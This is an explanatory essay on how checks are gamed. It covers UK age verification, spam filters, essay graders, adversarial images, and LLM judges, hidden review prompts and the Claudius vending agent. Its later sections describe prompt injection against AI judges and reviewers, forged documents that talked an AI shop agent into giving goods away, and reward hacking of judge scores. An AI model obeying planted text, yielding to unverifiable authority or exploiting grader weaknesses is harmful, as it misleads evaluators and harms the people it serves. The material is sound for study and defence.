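Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required many online services to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from pornography and some other harmful material. One permitted method is facial age estimation, in which software estimates a person's age from an image of their face. The service then uses how old the face in front of the camera looks as a proxy for the age of whoever will use the account.

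TechRadar's *Gamers are getting around Discord's new UK age verification tools* relayed a PC Gamer report that an adult video game character had passed the face check on the chat service Discord. The check required facial movements as a sign that the user was a live person. A still photograph can't make those movements, but players could change the character's expression. When TechRadar's writer, an adult, tried the check with his own face, it either changed its instructions before he could follow them or classified him as a young teenager. These anecdotes suggest that the check made both false acceptances and false rejections, but they don't show how often it made either.

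Surveys cover more people, but they measure what people report. Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, based its report *The Online Safety Act* on surveys and focus groups. *Gen Alpha is using makeup to pass age verification tech online* (Gioino, 2026) gives the main figures from the charity's survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Thirty-two per cent of the children said they had got round an age check within a two-month period, and 46 per cent thought the checks were easy to bypass.

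The table lists the most common methods. VPNs are services that can make a connection seem to come from another country. The figure for them is from *Response to Internet Matters report* by the Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body.

| What the child used | Share of children | What the service had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| A false date of birth | 13% | A typed date |
| Someone else's login | 9% | An account in another person's name |
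| Someone else's device | 8% | A device that another person had set up |
| A VPN | 7% | A connection apparently from abroad |

None of these methods involves fooling a camera. A box for entering a date of birth hardly tests age. A borrowed login is a case of reuse with the same weakness as a deposit receipt, because any check was done earlier, on somebody else, and the service still accepts the result. Twenty-six per cent of parents had let their child bypass a check, and 17 per cent had actively helped.

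Reports of children drawing facial hair on themselves attracted the most attention. The trade association confirmed with Internet Matters that these came only from the focus groups, so there is no percentage for how many children did it. One mother said that her son had drawn on a moustache and that the software had then verified him as 15. That estimate would get him past a minimum age of 13 but not past a check for adults.

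The association, whose members sell age checks, argues that credible liveness detection should defeat both a drawn moustache and a cartoon character. That is convincing for the cartoon character, but the boy with the moustache was alive and in front of the camera, so a liveness test ought to pass him. The age estimate has to withstand his disguise. Ricardo Amper, whose company Incode sells such technology, told Gioino that it must also be trained to recognise an altered face. The association's other recommendations include limits on retries and fresh checks on existing accounts. Of these two, only the fresh checks would help with borrowed logins.

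In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the regulator Ofcom counted over 69 million completed age checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. It concluded that circumvention "appears low", but warned that reporting bias may hide some of it. Many children did not need to fool a check, because almost half of the pornography services that children visited had none.

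Ofcom also found that some services had left out liveness detection or a challenge age. A challenge age is a pass mark set above the legal limit, so someone who looks only just old enough has to prove their age in another way. It involves the same trade-off as moving the acceptance window for coins, because fewer children get through but more young adults have to show a document.

The survey figures and Ofcom's count of checks don't measure the software's error rate, which requires testing it on faces of known age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published such a test in May 2024. According to Biometric Update's *UK peers slam Ofcom refusal to require biometric age estimation*, six algorithms had to judge whether children were under 13. Two had false positive rates below 10%, and the highest rate was just over 23%. These results apply to an age limit of 13, rather than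 16 or 18, and cover only ordinary mistakes. Measuring resistance to masks, screens and disguises requires a separate attack test, which has its own standard error rates.

The British government plans to ban under-16s from some social media in spring 2027. Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October to inform the debate in Parliament. *Determining User Age* (2026), a summary by the law firm TLT, lists the four methods that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective at that age: matching a face to photo ID, digital identity services, bank-based checks and facial age estimation. Ofcom accepts that no method is completely resistant to circumvention and plans to publish research on the problem within a year of the ban.

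In an Ofcom survey reported in Biometric Update's *Ofcom identifies 4 age assurance methods as highly-effective for 16 year-olds*, 30 per cent of people aged 11 to 17 had seen content in the past six months that was supposed to be off-limits to them. Of those, 12 per cent had used a VPN, which is under 4 per cent of the whole age group.

Julie Dawson of Yoti, which sells facial age estimation, told Biometric Update that with a threshold of 17 or 17.5, almost all British adults would pass a check for 16 in about a second. Her claim doesn't cover people aged 16 and 17, who would be entitled to use the services but would often look too young to pass. They would then need another way to prove their age, and about 150,000 of them have neither a passport nor a driving licence. Ofcom's suggestions for them include accredited proof-of-age cards, some of which are free.

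## Text that passes filters and graders without the required content

A spam filter or an essay grader checks words rather than metal or skin, and a writer can add any word at no expense. Passing such a check is therefore easier than making a slug, provided the writer can find out which words affect the result.

### Harmless words in spam

A naive Bayes spam filter learns from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. It scores each word by how much more often the word appears in spam, then adds up the scores for a new message:

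score = ln [*P*(spam) / *P*(legitimate)] + Σ ln [*P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | legitimate)].

Here *P*(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam, and *P*(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The total is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the message is spam, and the filter blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. A full version also scores absent words. The filter is called "naive" because it assumes that words appear independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail.

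Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is 0, and that the filter blocks anything with odds above 10 to 1, a score of 2.30. "Prize" appears in 20 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of legitimate mail, so it adds ln 20, or 3.00. The figures for "claim" are 10 and 2 per cent, so it adds 1.61. A message with both words scores 4.61, or odds of 100 to 1, and the filter blocks it. The sender then adds two harmless words, each of which appears in 2 per cent of spam and 8 per cent of legitimate mail. Each word lowers the score by 1.39. The total falls to 1.83, or odds of about 6 to 1, and the message gets through. It still contains the prize offer, and a reader would hardly notice the extra words.

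A coin has to pass every test in the validator, so one with the right weight but the wrong metal is rejected. A filter that adds scores, by contrast, lets good features make up for bad ones.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many harmless words a spammer needed to add to get a message past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. One filter used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, which also adds up a weight for each word but is trained to pick the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10 per cent of legitimate messages, though some of that figure came from users' labelling mistakes. The filters were more vulnerable when set to block 5 per cent.

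Adding random dictionary words to spam made the filter more likely to catch it, because so much spam already contained random words that such words had become, on average, a sign of spam. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. A spammer could do better still by sending test messages to the filter and choosing words according to which messages got through.

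| How the spammer chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes (test messages sent) | Words needed, maximum entropy (test messages sent) |
|---|---|---|
| From public word counts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| By a quick search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| By a thorough search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. The figures in its first row come from different word lists. With the list that took 112 words against naive Bayes, a spammer needed 735 against the other filter. A spammer who didn't know which filter was in use would have needed about 256 words with the best single list. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get ten million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protected 1,000 accounts.

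On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than the other filter, so someone comparing everyday error rates would have chosen it. But it was easier to game. Nine words could defeat it because it relied heavily on a few words that strongly indicated whether a message was spam.

Lowd and Meek found one remedy that worked, retraining the filter often. When they padded spam with up to 100 words from a list of 1,000, the naive Bayes filter blocked between 63 and 87 per cent less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter over 99 per cent less. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. But the padding in this test came from the same lists as the padding in the new training data. They did not search for a new list to use against the retrained filters, and said only that they assumed and hoped that filters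 could be retrained faster than spammers could find new words.

### Rare words and nonsense essays

E-rater is an essay-scoring program made by Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists the nine features e-rater used in 2014, covering errors of grammar, usage and mechanics, the essay's development and organisation, sentence variety, the rarity and length of words, and the use of prepositions and common word pairings. A 2016 version added measures of grammaticality, coherence and the use of source material. A linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to give a score, so, as with the spam filter, a strength in one feature can make up for a weakness in another.

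Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, had fooled such programs before with essays he wrote himself. Defenders of the programs replied that an expert writer could do this but a student could not. He and three colleagues therefore wrote the BABEL generator, a program with no understanding of what it writes, which turns a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman lists the marks that e-rater gave 38 of these essays on an ETS practice site for the GRE. Sixteen got the top mark of 6, eighteen got a 5, and the four shortest got a 4. E-rater did not score one further essay and displayed a notice that it was too long.

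These marks show how e-rater worked on its own, but in the real exam it supplied only one of the two scores for each essay. According to Cahill and colleagues, who were arguing ETS's side, if e-rater scored an essay much higher than the human rater did, the essay went to more human raters and ETS usually discarded the machine's score.

The ETS team repeated the experiment with over 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none as suspicious. The 2016 version gave many of them a 3, which was still far too high.

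Cahill and colleagues then compared the features of BABEL essays with those of essays students had written in good faith. Every BABEL essay had rarer vocabulary than any of the student essays. But e-rater's formula counted rare words as a sign of good writing, and its acceptance window for vocabulary in effect had a lower limit but no upper one, so it couldn't detect when an essay used too many.

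This made BABEL easy to catch. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's own features, and it correctly classified all 41,260 unseen test essays, about half of them from BABEL. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams to see how many honest students it would flag. Their abstract reports 76, but their breakdown by exam task adds up to 90, which is still only about one essay in 5,000. Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays a 1 or judged them impossible to score. A flag sends the essay to another human rater, so a mistaken flag does little harm.

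The detector's perfect result against one program's output doesn't mean that it can recognise nonsense, because it relies on patterns specific to that program. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay with some nonsense mixed into reasonable text would be harder to spot. They also tried a more general measure, based on how closely related in meaning an essay's words are. BABEL essays scored well below students' essays on four of the five exam tasks. On the fifth, in which students summarise two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably. The measure needs more work, but it does test for something that nonsense lacks.

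Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. He argued that the real problem is test-preparation companies, which know what e-rater rewards and teach students to supply it, improving their scores but not their writing. The ETS figures support his first point, since the detector found almost nothing to flag in 434,656 real essays, but they don't measure how much coaching helps. Cahill and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Bejar and others, who replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the scores stayed the same. This suggests that memorising a list of impressive words helps little by itself, though a coached student would probably change more than the vocabulary.

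Outside the exam room, students now have a far better generator than BABEL. Hao (2026), a research director at ETS, reports in *AI-assisted Writing* that when GRE essays by people and by generative AI were compared, the AI essays did better on language features even where their arguments were thin, and e-rater scored them higher than trained human raters did. Hao explains that ETS trained e-rater on essays by people, for whom good grammar and clear organisation usually went with good reasoning, whereas AI can produce the grammar and organisation without the reasoning.

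Hao says that this doesn't make e-rater flawed, because AI has changed the assumptions behind it. That is partly fair, but BABEL had already shown that an essay could have the features e-rater scores without the reasoning. AI now lets anyone produce such an essay. Hao wants future systems to give more weight to evidence and argument, and to screen out AI-written essays where the rules forbid them. He reports that detectors can identify these essays with high accuracy but will need updating as new models appear. He thinks the main risk is in unsupervised assignments, since test centres can keep AI tools out.

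### A constant answer that beat real models

Developers use large language models as judges to score other models because human raters are slow and expensive. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, the model under test answers 805 instructions, and a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The tested model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model", a program that gives the same text in reply to every instruction. A human judge would never prefer this text, since it answers nothing. With the automatic judge, texts that praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1 per cent of the time. A text whose layout imitated the form in which the judge receives the answers scored 76.8 per cent, because the judge processed part of the answer as part of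 the form. Adding text found by an automated search raised the score to 86.5 per cent, when the best verified real model stood at 57.5 per cent.

The judge was a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges. The failure has a more general cause, which is that a language model reads its instructions and the text it is judging as a single stream of words, much as old telephone exchanges received commands and voices on the same line. Zheng and colleagues also tested two open models as judges, a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3. The layout alone won less than 3 per cent of the time with either model, perhaps because they were worse at following instructions, including planted ones. After a search aimed at these models, the win rate passed 95 per cent with both.

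AlpacaEval corrects its win rates for length because judges had tended to favour long answers. This protection against gaming by length helped the constant answer, which was short, and raised its win rate from 76.9 to 86.5 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues tested two defences, and neither worked. The first was to keep the judge's form secret and publish only reworded versions. Text they found by searching on the reworded versions still won 92.1 per cent of comparisons on the original, with one of the open models as judge. The second was a filter that rejected text with improbable word sequences. When they set its limit high enough to pass every answer from the reference model, the text that scored 76.8 per cent also passed. Keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not have helped either, because they assumed throughout that the cheat had no access to them. When developers use a judge's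 scores as a training reward, a model in training can come across such weaknesses without anyone looking for them.

### Hidden text for AI reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to review one another's manuscripts, and some reviewers hand the job to a language model. Lin (2025) reports in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* that 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv were found in July 2025 to contain hidden instructions to such a model, for example in white type on a white page. In ten manuscripts, the instructions were to write a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The other three had more detailed instructions, which listed the strengths that the review should praise.

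None of this shows that the hidden text worked on those 18 papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of the research, cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised the ratings AI reviewers gave and reduced the number of weaknesses they reported.

One of the authors involved defended the hidden text as a test of whether reviewers were obeying the rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to write reviews with language models, so only a reviewer who broke the rule could have been misled. ICML rejected this excuse in its *Publication Ethics* and called the practice scientific misconduct. It pointed out that an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is at fault even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. The organisers found a handful of cases among the papers they had already accepted, but kept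 the papers because the conference was about a week away. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes an author whose paper was rejected by a major conference before review because it contained a hidden instruction, although the conference's policies didn't explicitly forbid such instructions.

ICML then used the same weakness to catch reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers hid an instruction in every paper submitted for 2026, telling any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so any given pair had a chance of less than one in ten billion. They estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole conference at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged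 review.

The method caught 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. Some of them had to review in order to submit their own papers, and ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. The true number of violations must be higher. In trials, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time, but not always, and a reviewer who reworded the model's text or found the instruction would have escaped detection. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless reviewers.

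NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also planted hidden text in its 2026 papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw the hidden instruction when he converted a paper to another file format. He thought the authors had added it to cheat and rejected the paper, then withdrew the rejection when he found hidden text in a second one. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without finding out. Sara Atito, a researcher at the University of Surrey, noticed the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. A repeated instruction is easier to recognise as a trap than a new pair of phrases for each paper. Auer also objected that the practice treats reviewers as suspects, while Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said that researchers had overwhelmingly supported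 it.

Software can remove hidden text before anyone reviews the paper. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes a step that strips invisible characters and white text from a manuscript. It also compares the text stored in the file, which a machine reads, with what appears on the page, and sends any mismatch to a person. This comparison doesn't depend on knowing how the hidden instruction is worded. The step would presumably also remove hidden text that a conference had added as a trap.

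A check for hidden white text would not catch problems in the visible text. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, rewriting a paper without changing its meaning can also change an AI reviewer's verdict, and some AI reviewers have looked favourably on machine-written papers that report experiments nobody carried out. Papers with invented experiments are much harder to screen for than white text, because they may look normal on the page.

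### How reliable AI judges were in 2026

Current judges do better than the early ones on ordinary text. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. Length hardly mattered any more. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011. However, they tried only one set of judging instructions.

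The order of the answers still affected some judges' verdicts. If each pair appears in both orders, a fair judge should choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was 19 points away. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test. Repeating a test can't reveal this kind of bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdicts each time.

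Norman and colleagues also argue that the usual measure of a judge's quality, how often it agrees with people, is too generous because some agreement happens by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons, judges that agreed with people about 85 per cent of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48.

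Chance seems to explain only part of that gap. If two verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figures exclude comparisons that people called ties, but kappa appears to include them, so ties probably explain much of the rest. On a benchmark where answers are objectively right or wrong, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.875.

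Changes that should make no difference to a text's score can still move it. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested four judges at the research organisation RAND by making such changes. On two of the three benchmarks where they tried it, changing blank lines, spacing and indentation disrupted the judges' marking more than rewording did. The judges were least reliable on school essays marked from 1 to 6. In the worst result for rewording, a judge gave the expected mark to only four of the ten essays. Each test used only ten essays, however, and the judges' marks were on average within half a point of the expected ones, so most of the misses were small.

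Dev and colleagues also edited 16 records of an AI agent's work to show the agent breaking its rules. Three of the judges caught 14 of the 16, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. None of these tests included a search for text that would fool the judge, like the one Zheng and colleagues ran, so the results measure ordinary error, not resistance to gaming.

Adding more judges works only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore counts the correlation between judges' errors as part of their reliability. The coin validator had the same problem because its second measurement only repeated the first.

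### The shop in the newsroom

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem when it appointed one AI agent to supervise another. In November 2025 it lent the Wall Street Journal a vending business, built with the start-up Andon Labs and run by a Claude model called Claudius. According to The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), Claudius started with $1,000, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers in the office chat. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with a touch screen. It had no locks or sensors, so Claudius's judgment was the only check to get past.

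Claudius at first refused to order a PlayStation under any conditions. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told it that it had broken a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also bought the PlayStation and gave it away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

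Anthropic then installed a newer model and a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. For a while the two agents refused requests for discounts. Long returned with forged documents. One described the business as a company whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. Another recorded a board meeting that suspended Cash's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales.

Claudius told Cash that the papers looked fabricated and appeared to be an attempt at fraud. Cash replied that Long must get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting on the record, and that Claudius should accept no orders until then. Both responses were sensible, but after the two agents talked further, Cash accepted the board's decision and everything was free again.

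Only someone with authority over the shop was supposed to be able to change how it ran. But Claudius and Cash could judge only whether a message sounded official and whether the documents looked right, and a customer could supply both. Even the confirmation Cash asked for would have been weak evidence, because the forged minutes had named people in the chat as board members. To check authority, the agents would have needed a record of who was in charge that customers could not change.

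Persistence also helped. The journalists could try again after a refusal, as a customer can after a machine returns a slug, but a coin validator doesn't have to store earlier attempts. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long message history may have filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, so that it lost track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it offers to customers.

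*Project Vend* (2025) describes the changes Anthropic made after its first trial of the shop in its own office. Claudius got newer models, better web search, and records of customers and suppliers. It could also always see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic required it to look up prices and delivery times for new products before quoting any. This was among the most useful changes, and the shop began to make money. The changes were not a response to the Journal's test, which covered both the old set-up and the new one.

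Cash, the chief executive, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half after Cash arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

Anthropic's own staff had also persuaded Claudius with claims it couldn't verify. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole section of the company had voted a certain way. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in. Anthropic attributed much of this to the model's training to be helpful, which made it behave more like a friend than a shopkeeper. Anthropic had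 added no new safeguards against manipulation for the second phase, and none of the changes it described gave either agent a way to confirm who could overrule the chief executive.

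## Adversarial examples, or inputs found by computation

The journalists who talked Claudius into giving away its stock had to guess which arguments would work. Someone who can calculate how a check's score changes with each part of an input can use a program to search for inputs that work. Most adversarial examples are found this way.

### Many small changes to one score

A linear classifier is the easiest to search. It multiplies each measured value by a weight and adds up the results, as e-rater does with its features. For an image, the measured values are the brightnesses of the pixels:

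score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*,

where *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight and *b* is a constant. Suppose that a positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". To raise the score without changing any pixel by more than *ε*, a program brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by *ε* and darkens each pixel that has a negative weight by *ε*. Every change then pushes the score upwards, and the total rise is

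*ε*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = *εmn*,

where *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out what the *n* in this formula implies. Adding pixels does not increase the largest change to any one of them, but it does increase the effect on the score.

A photograph might have 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255 and a weight of either 0.0004 or −0.0004. Suppose a picture of a cat scores −2. If the score is a log-odds, like the spam filter's, the odds are 7.4 to 1 in favour of "cat". Brightening every pixel with a positive weight by one step, and darkening every pixel with a negative weight by one step, adds 10,000 × 0.0004 = 4 to the score. The score becomes 2, and the odds become 7.4 to 1 in favour of "dog". A viewer would not notice a change of one step in 255.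 Changing a single pixel could not have this effect, because turning it from black to white moves the score by only about 0.1.

Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If each pixel moves one step up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the shift in the score has a standard deviation of 0.0004 × √10,000 = 0.04. The cat picture's score would have to shift by 50 standard deviations to reach zero. A tester who tried only random noise would conclude that the classifier was extremely stable.

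The example keeps the weights fixed, but a classifier for larger images may give each pixel less weight. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, the effect of the coordinated change still grows, but with √*n* instead of *n*, while the effect of random noise stays the same.

When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. They changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to see, but people can still read the digits easily. The images had only 784 pixels, so there were fewer small changes to add up than in a photograph.

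### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of brightening one pixel depends on the others. For a given image, however, a program can calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The list of these responses is called the gradient, and the search uses it in place of the weights. The standard training procedure for networks already calculates gradients efficiently, so the search can use the same method.

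The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction makes the network's answer worse:

*η* = *ε* sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)).

Here *η* is the change to the image *x*, *y* is the correct label, *θ* stands for the network's trained parameters, and *J* is the loss. Training is meant to reduce the loss, which is high when the network gives the wrong label. On handwritten digits, a single step of this kind made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

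The gradient is exact only at the starting image. A more thorough search takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and steps again, while keeping the total change within the limit. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with this repeated version in 2016, and with a targeted version that steers the image towards a chosen wrong label.

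Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks whose response is made up of many linear pieces. If the argument were strictly true, an image and its altered version should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the response was less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. This rules out the strict version of the argument, but a score can keep rising across many slightly different pieces, and the success of a single step shows that the slope at the starting image is often enough to choose how to alter it.

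### Spam and malware before deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the first report of adversarial examples for deep networks, those with many layers. They looked for the smallest change *r* that would make a network *f* give an image *x* a chosen label *l*:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

with every pixel kept within the normal brightness range. The length ‖*r*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An exact solution is hard to compute, but an approximate search found a barely visible change for every image they tried. One network labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich".

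They compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. The classifier still labelled 51 per cent of the digits correctly when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read them. The calculated changes were about one-sixteenth as large, but the classifier labelled none of the altered digits correctly.

Security researchers had seen the problem before image researchers did. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to work on spam filters in 2004, which Lowd and Meek soon followed up. In 2005, spammers began putting their messages inside pictures, where text filters could not detect them. Once filters could extract the words, spammers covered the pictures with noise.

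In work dating from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017). According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), this was the first demonstration that optimisation could evade a learned classifier, and it came before the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. A malware writer must change the file without breaking its harmful function. Similarly, the limit on pixel changes in images is meant to ensure that the picture still shows the same thing.

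### Searching from outside

Calculating a gradient requires the network's parameters. White-box attacks have full access to the network, and Biggio and Roli recommend them for finding the worst damage a classifier might suffer. An attacker can still search for adversarial inputs when the parameters are hidden.

An attacker can learn from the check's answers instead. If the linear classifier in the example reported its score, a program could change one pixel at a time and record how the score changed, and 10,001 queries would reveal all 10,000 weights. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, used an even simpler method on deep networks, altering a randomly chosen pixel, or a small set of pixels, and observing the output. They suggested this search as a first test for network designers because it exposed weaknesses despite being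 crude.

An attacker can also use transfer, which means running the search on a different model whose parameters are available and submitting the result to the real check. Szegedy and colleagues measured how well this works by altering images of digits to fool one network and showing them to two others. The table gives the share that each network got wrong.

| Digits shown | Network they were made for | Different design, same training images | Same design, different training images |
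|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that worked | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of similar size | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same change, enlarged | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of the enlarged size | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change that makes one network misclassify an image is closely fitted to that network and transfers poorly to others. When the changes were roughly half again as large, one of the other two networks misclassified most of the digits and the other misclassified nearly half. Testing transfer with only the smallest changes therefore underestimates the risk.

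Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to networks learning similar weights when trained for the same task, so a change to the input that raises one network's loss tends to raise another's. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. For the same reason, averaging several networks gives little protection. Images designed to fool one network in a group of twelve produced an error rate of 87.9 per cent for the whole group.

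### Pictures of nothing

In all these cases the label changes although the picture still shows the same thing. A classifier can also confidently label a picture that shows nothing recognizable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such "fooling images" with an evolutionary search. Their program randomly changed a population of images, scored the results with a network, and kept the highest-scoring image for each label. It needed only the scores, so this was also a search by queries.

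In fewer than 50 rounds, the search produced unrecognisable images that a network trained to read handwritten digits labelled as digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. A network trained on photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool with images that resembled television static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence in these images was only about 22 per cent, although 45 categories had an image that scored at least 99 per cent. For images built from regular patterns, the median confidence reached 88 per cent, about the same as for real photographs.

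Many of these images contained a recognisable fragment of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The search only had to produce features that set a category apart from the others, not the whole object. Some images looked like their category once a viewer knew the label. Nguyen and colleagues entered some of the images in a university museum's art competition, and the museum accepted and displayed them.

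They then tried to repair the networks by adding a "fooling image" category and retraining. The digit reader was no harder to fool after 15 rounds of retraining. The photograph classifier improved, with its median confidence in new fooling images falling from 88 to 12 per cent, but it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the new category. The same kind of program had drawn those pictures, and the classifier had apparently learned its style, as the detector for BABEL essays had learned the style of one generator.

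Fooling a classifier in this way may not require a search. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random static to a digit classifier, which gave 98 per cent of them a digit label with a probability above one half. The classifier had to divide its probability among ten digits, with no option for "none of these", whereas a coin validator can return objects that match no coin. When the researchers had the classifier score each digit separately, so that it could reject all ten, the error rate on static fell to 68 per cent.

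A different design, the radial basis function (RBF) network, accepted none of the static. Like a coin window with limits on both sides, it gives a high score only to inputs close to a central example, whereas a linear score keeps rising the further an input moves in the right direction. The RBF network was still wrong on 55 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. Such networks do not generalise well to genuine inputs that look different from their examples, just as a narrow coin window rejects some genuine coins.

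### Which of these is a slug?

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example. A small change alters only the classifier's label in a sensitivity example, and only the label people would give in an invariance example. The paper leaves out images that people cannot label, so fooling images need their own row in the table.

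| Failure | What people see | What the classifier does | Nearest case at a coin machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity example | The same thing as before | Changes its label | A quarter refused because of an invisible scratch |
| Invariance example | Something different | Keeps its label | A foreign coin accepted as a quarter |
| Fooling image | Nothing recognisable | Gives a confident label | A blank disc accepted as a quarter |

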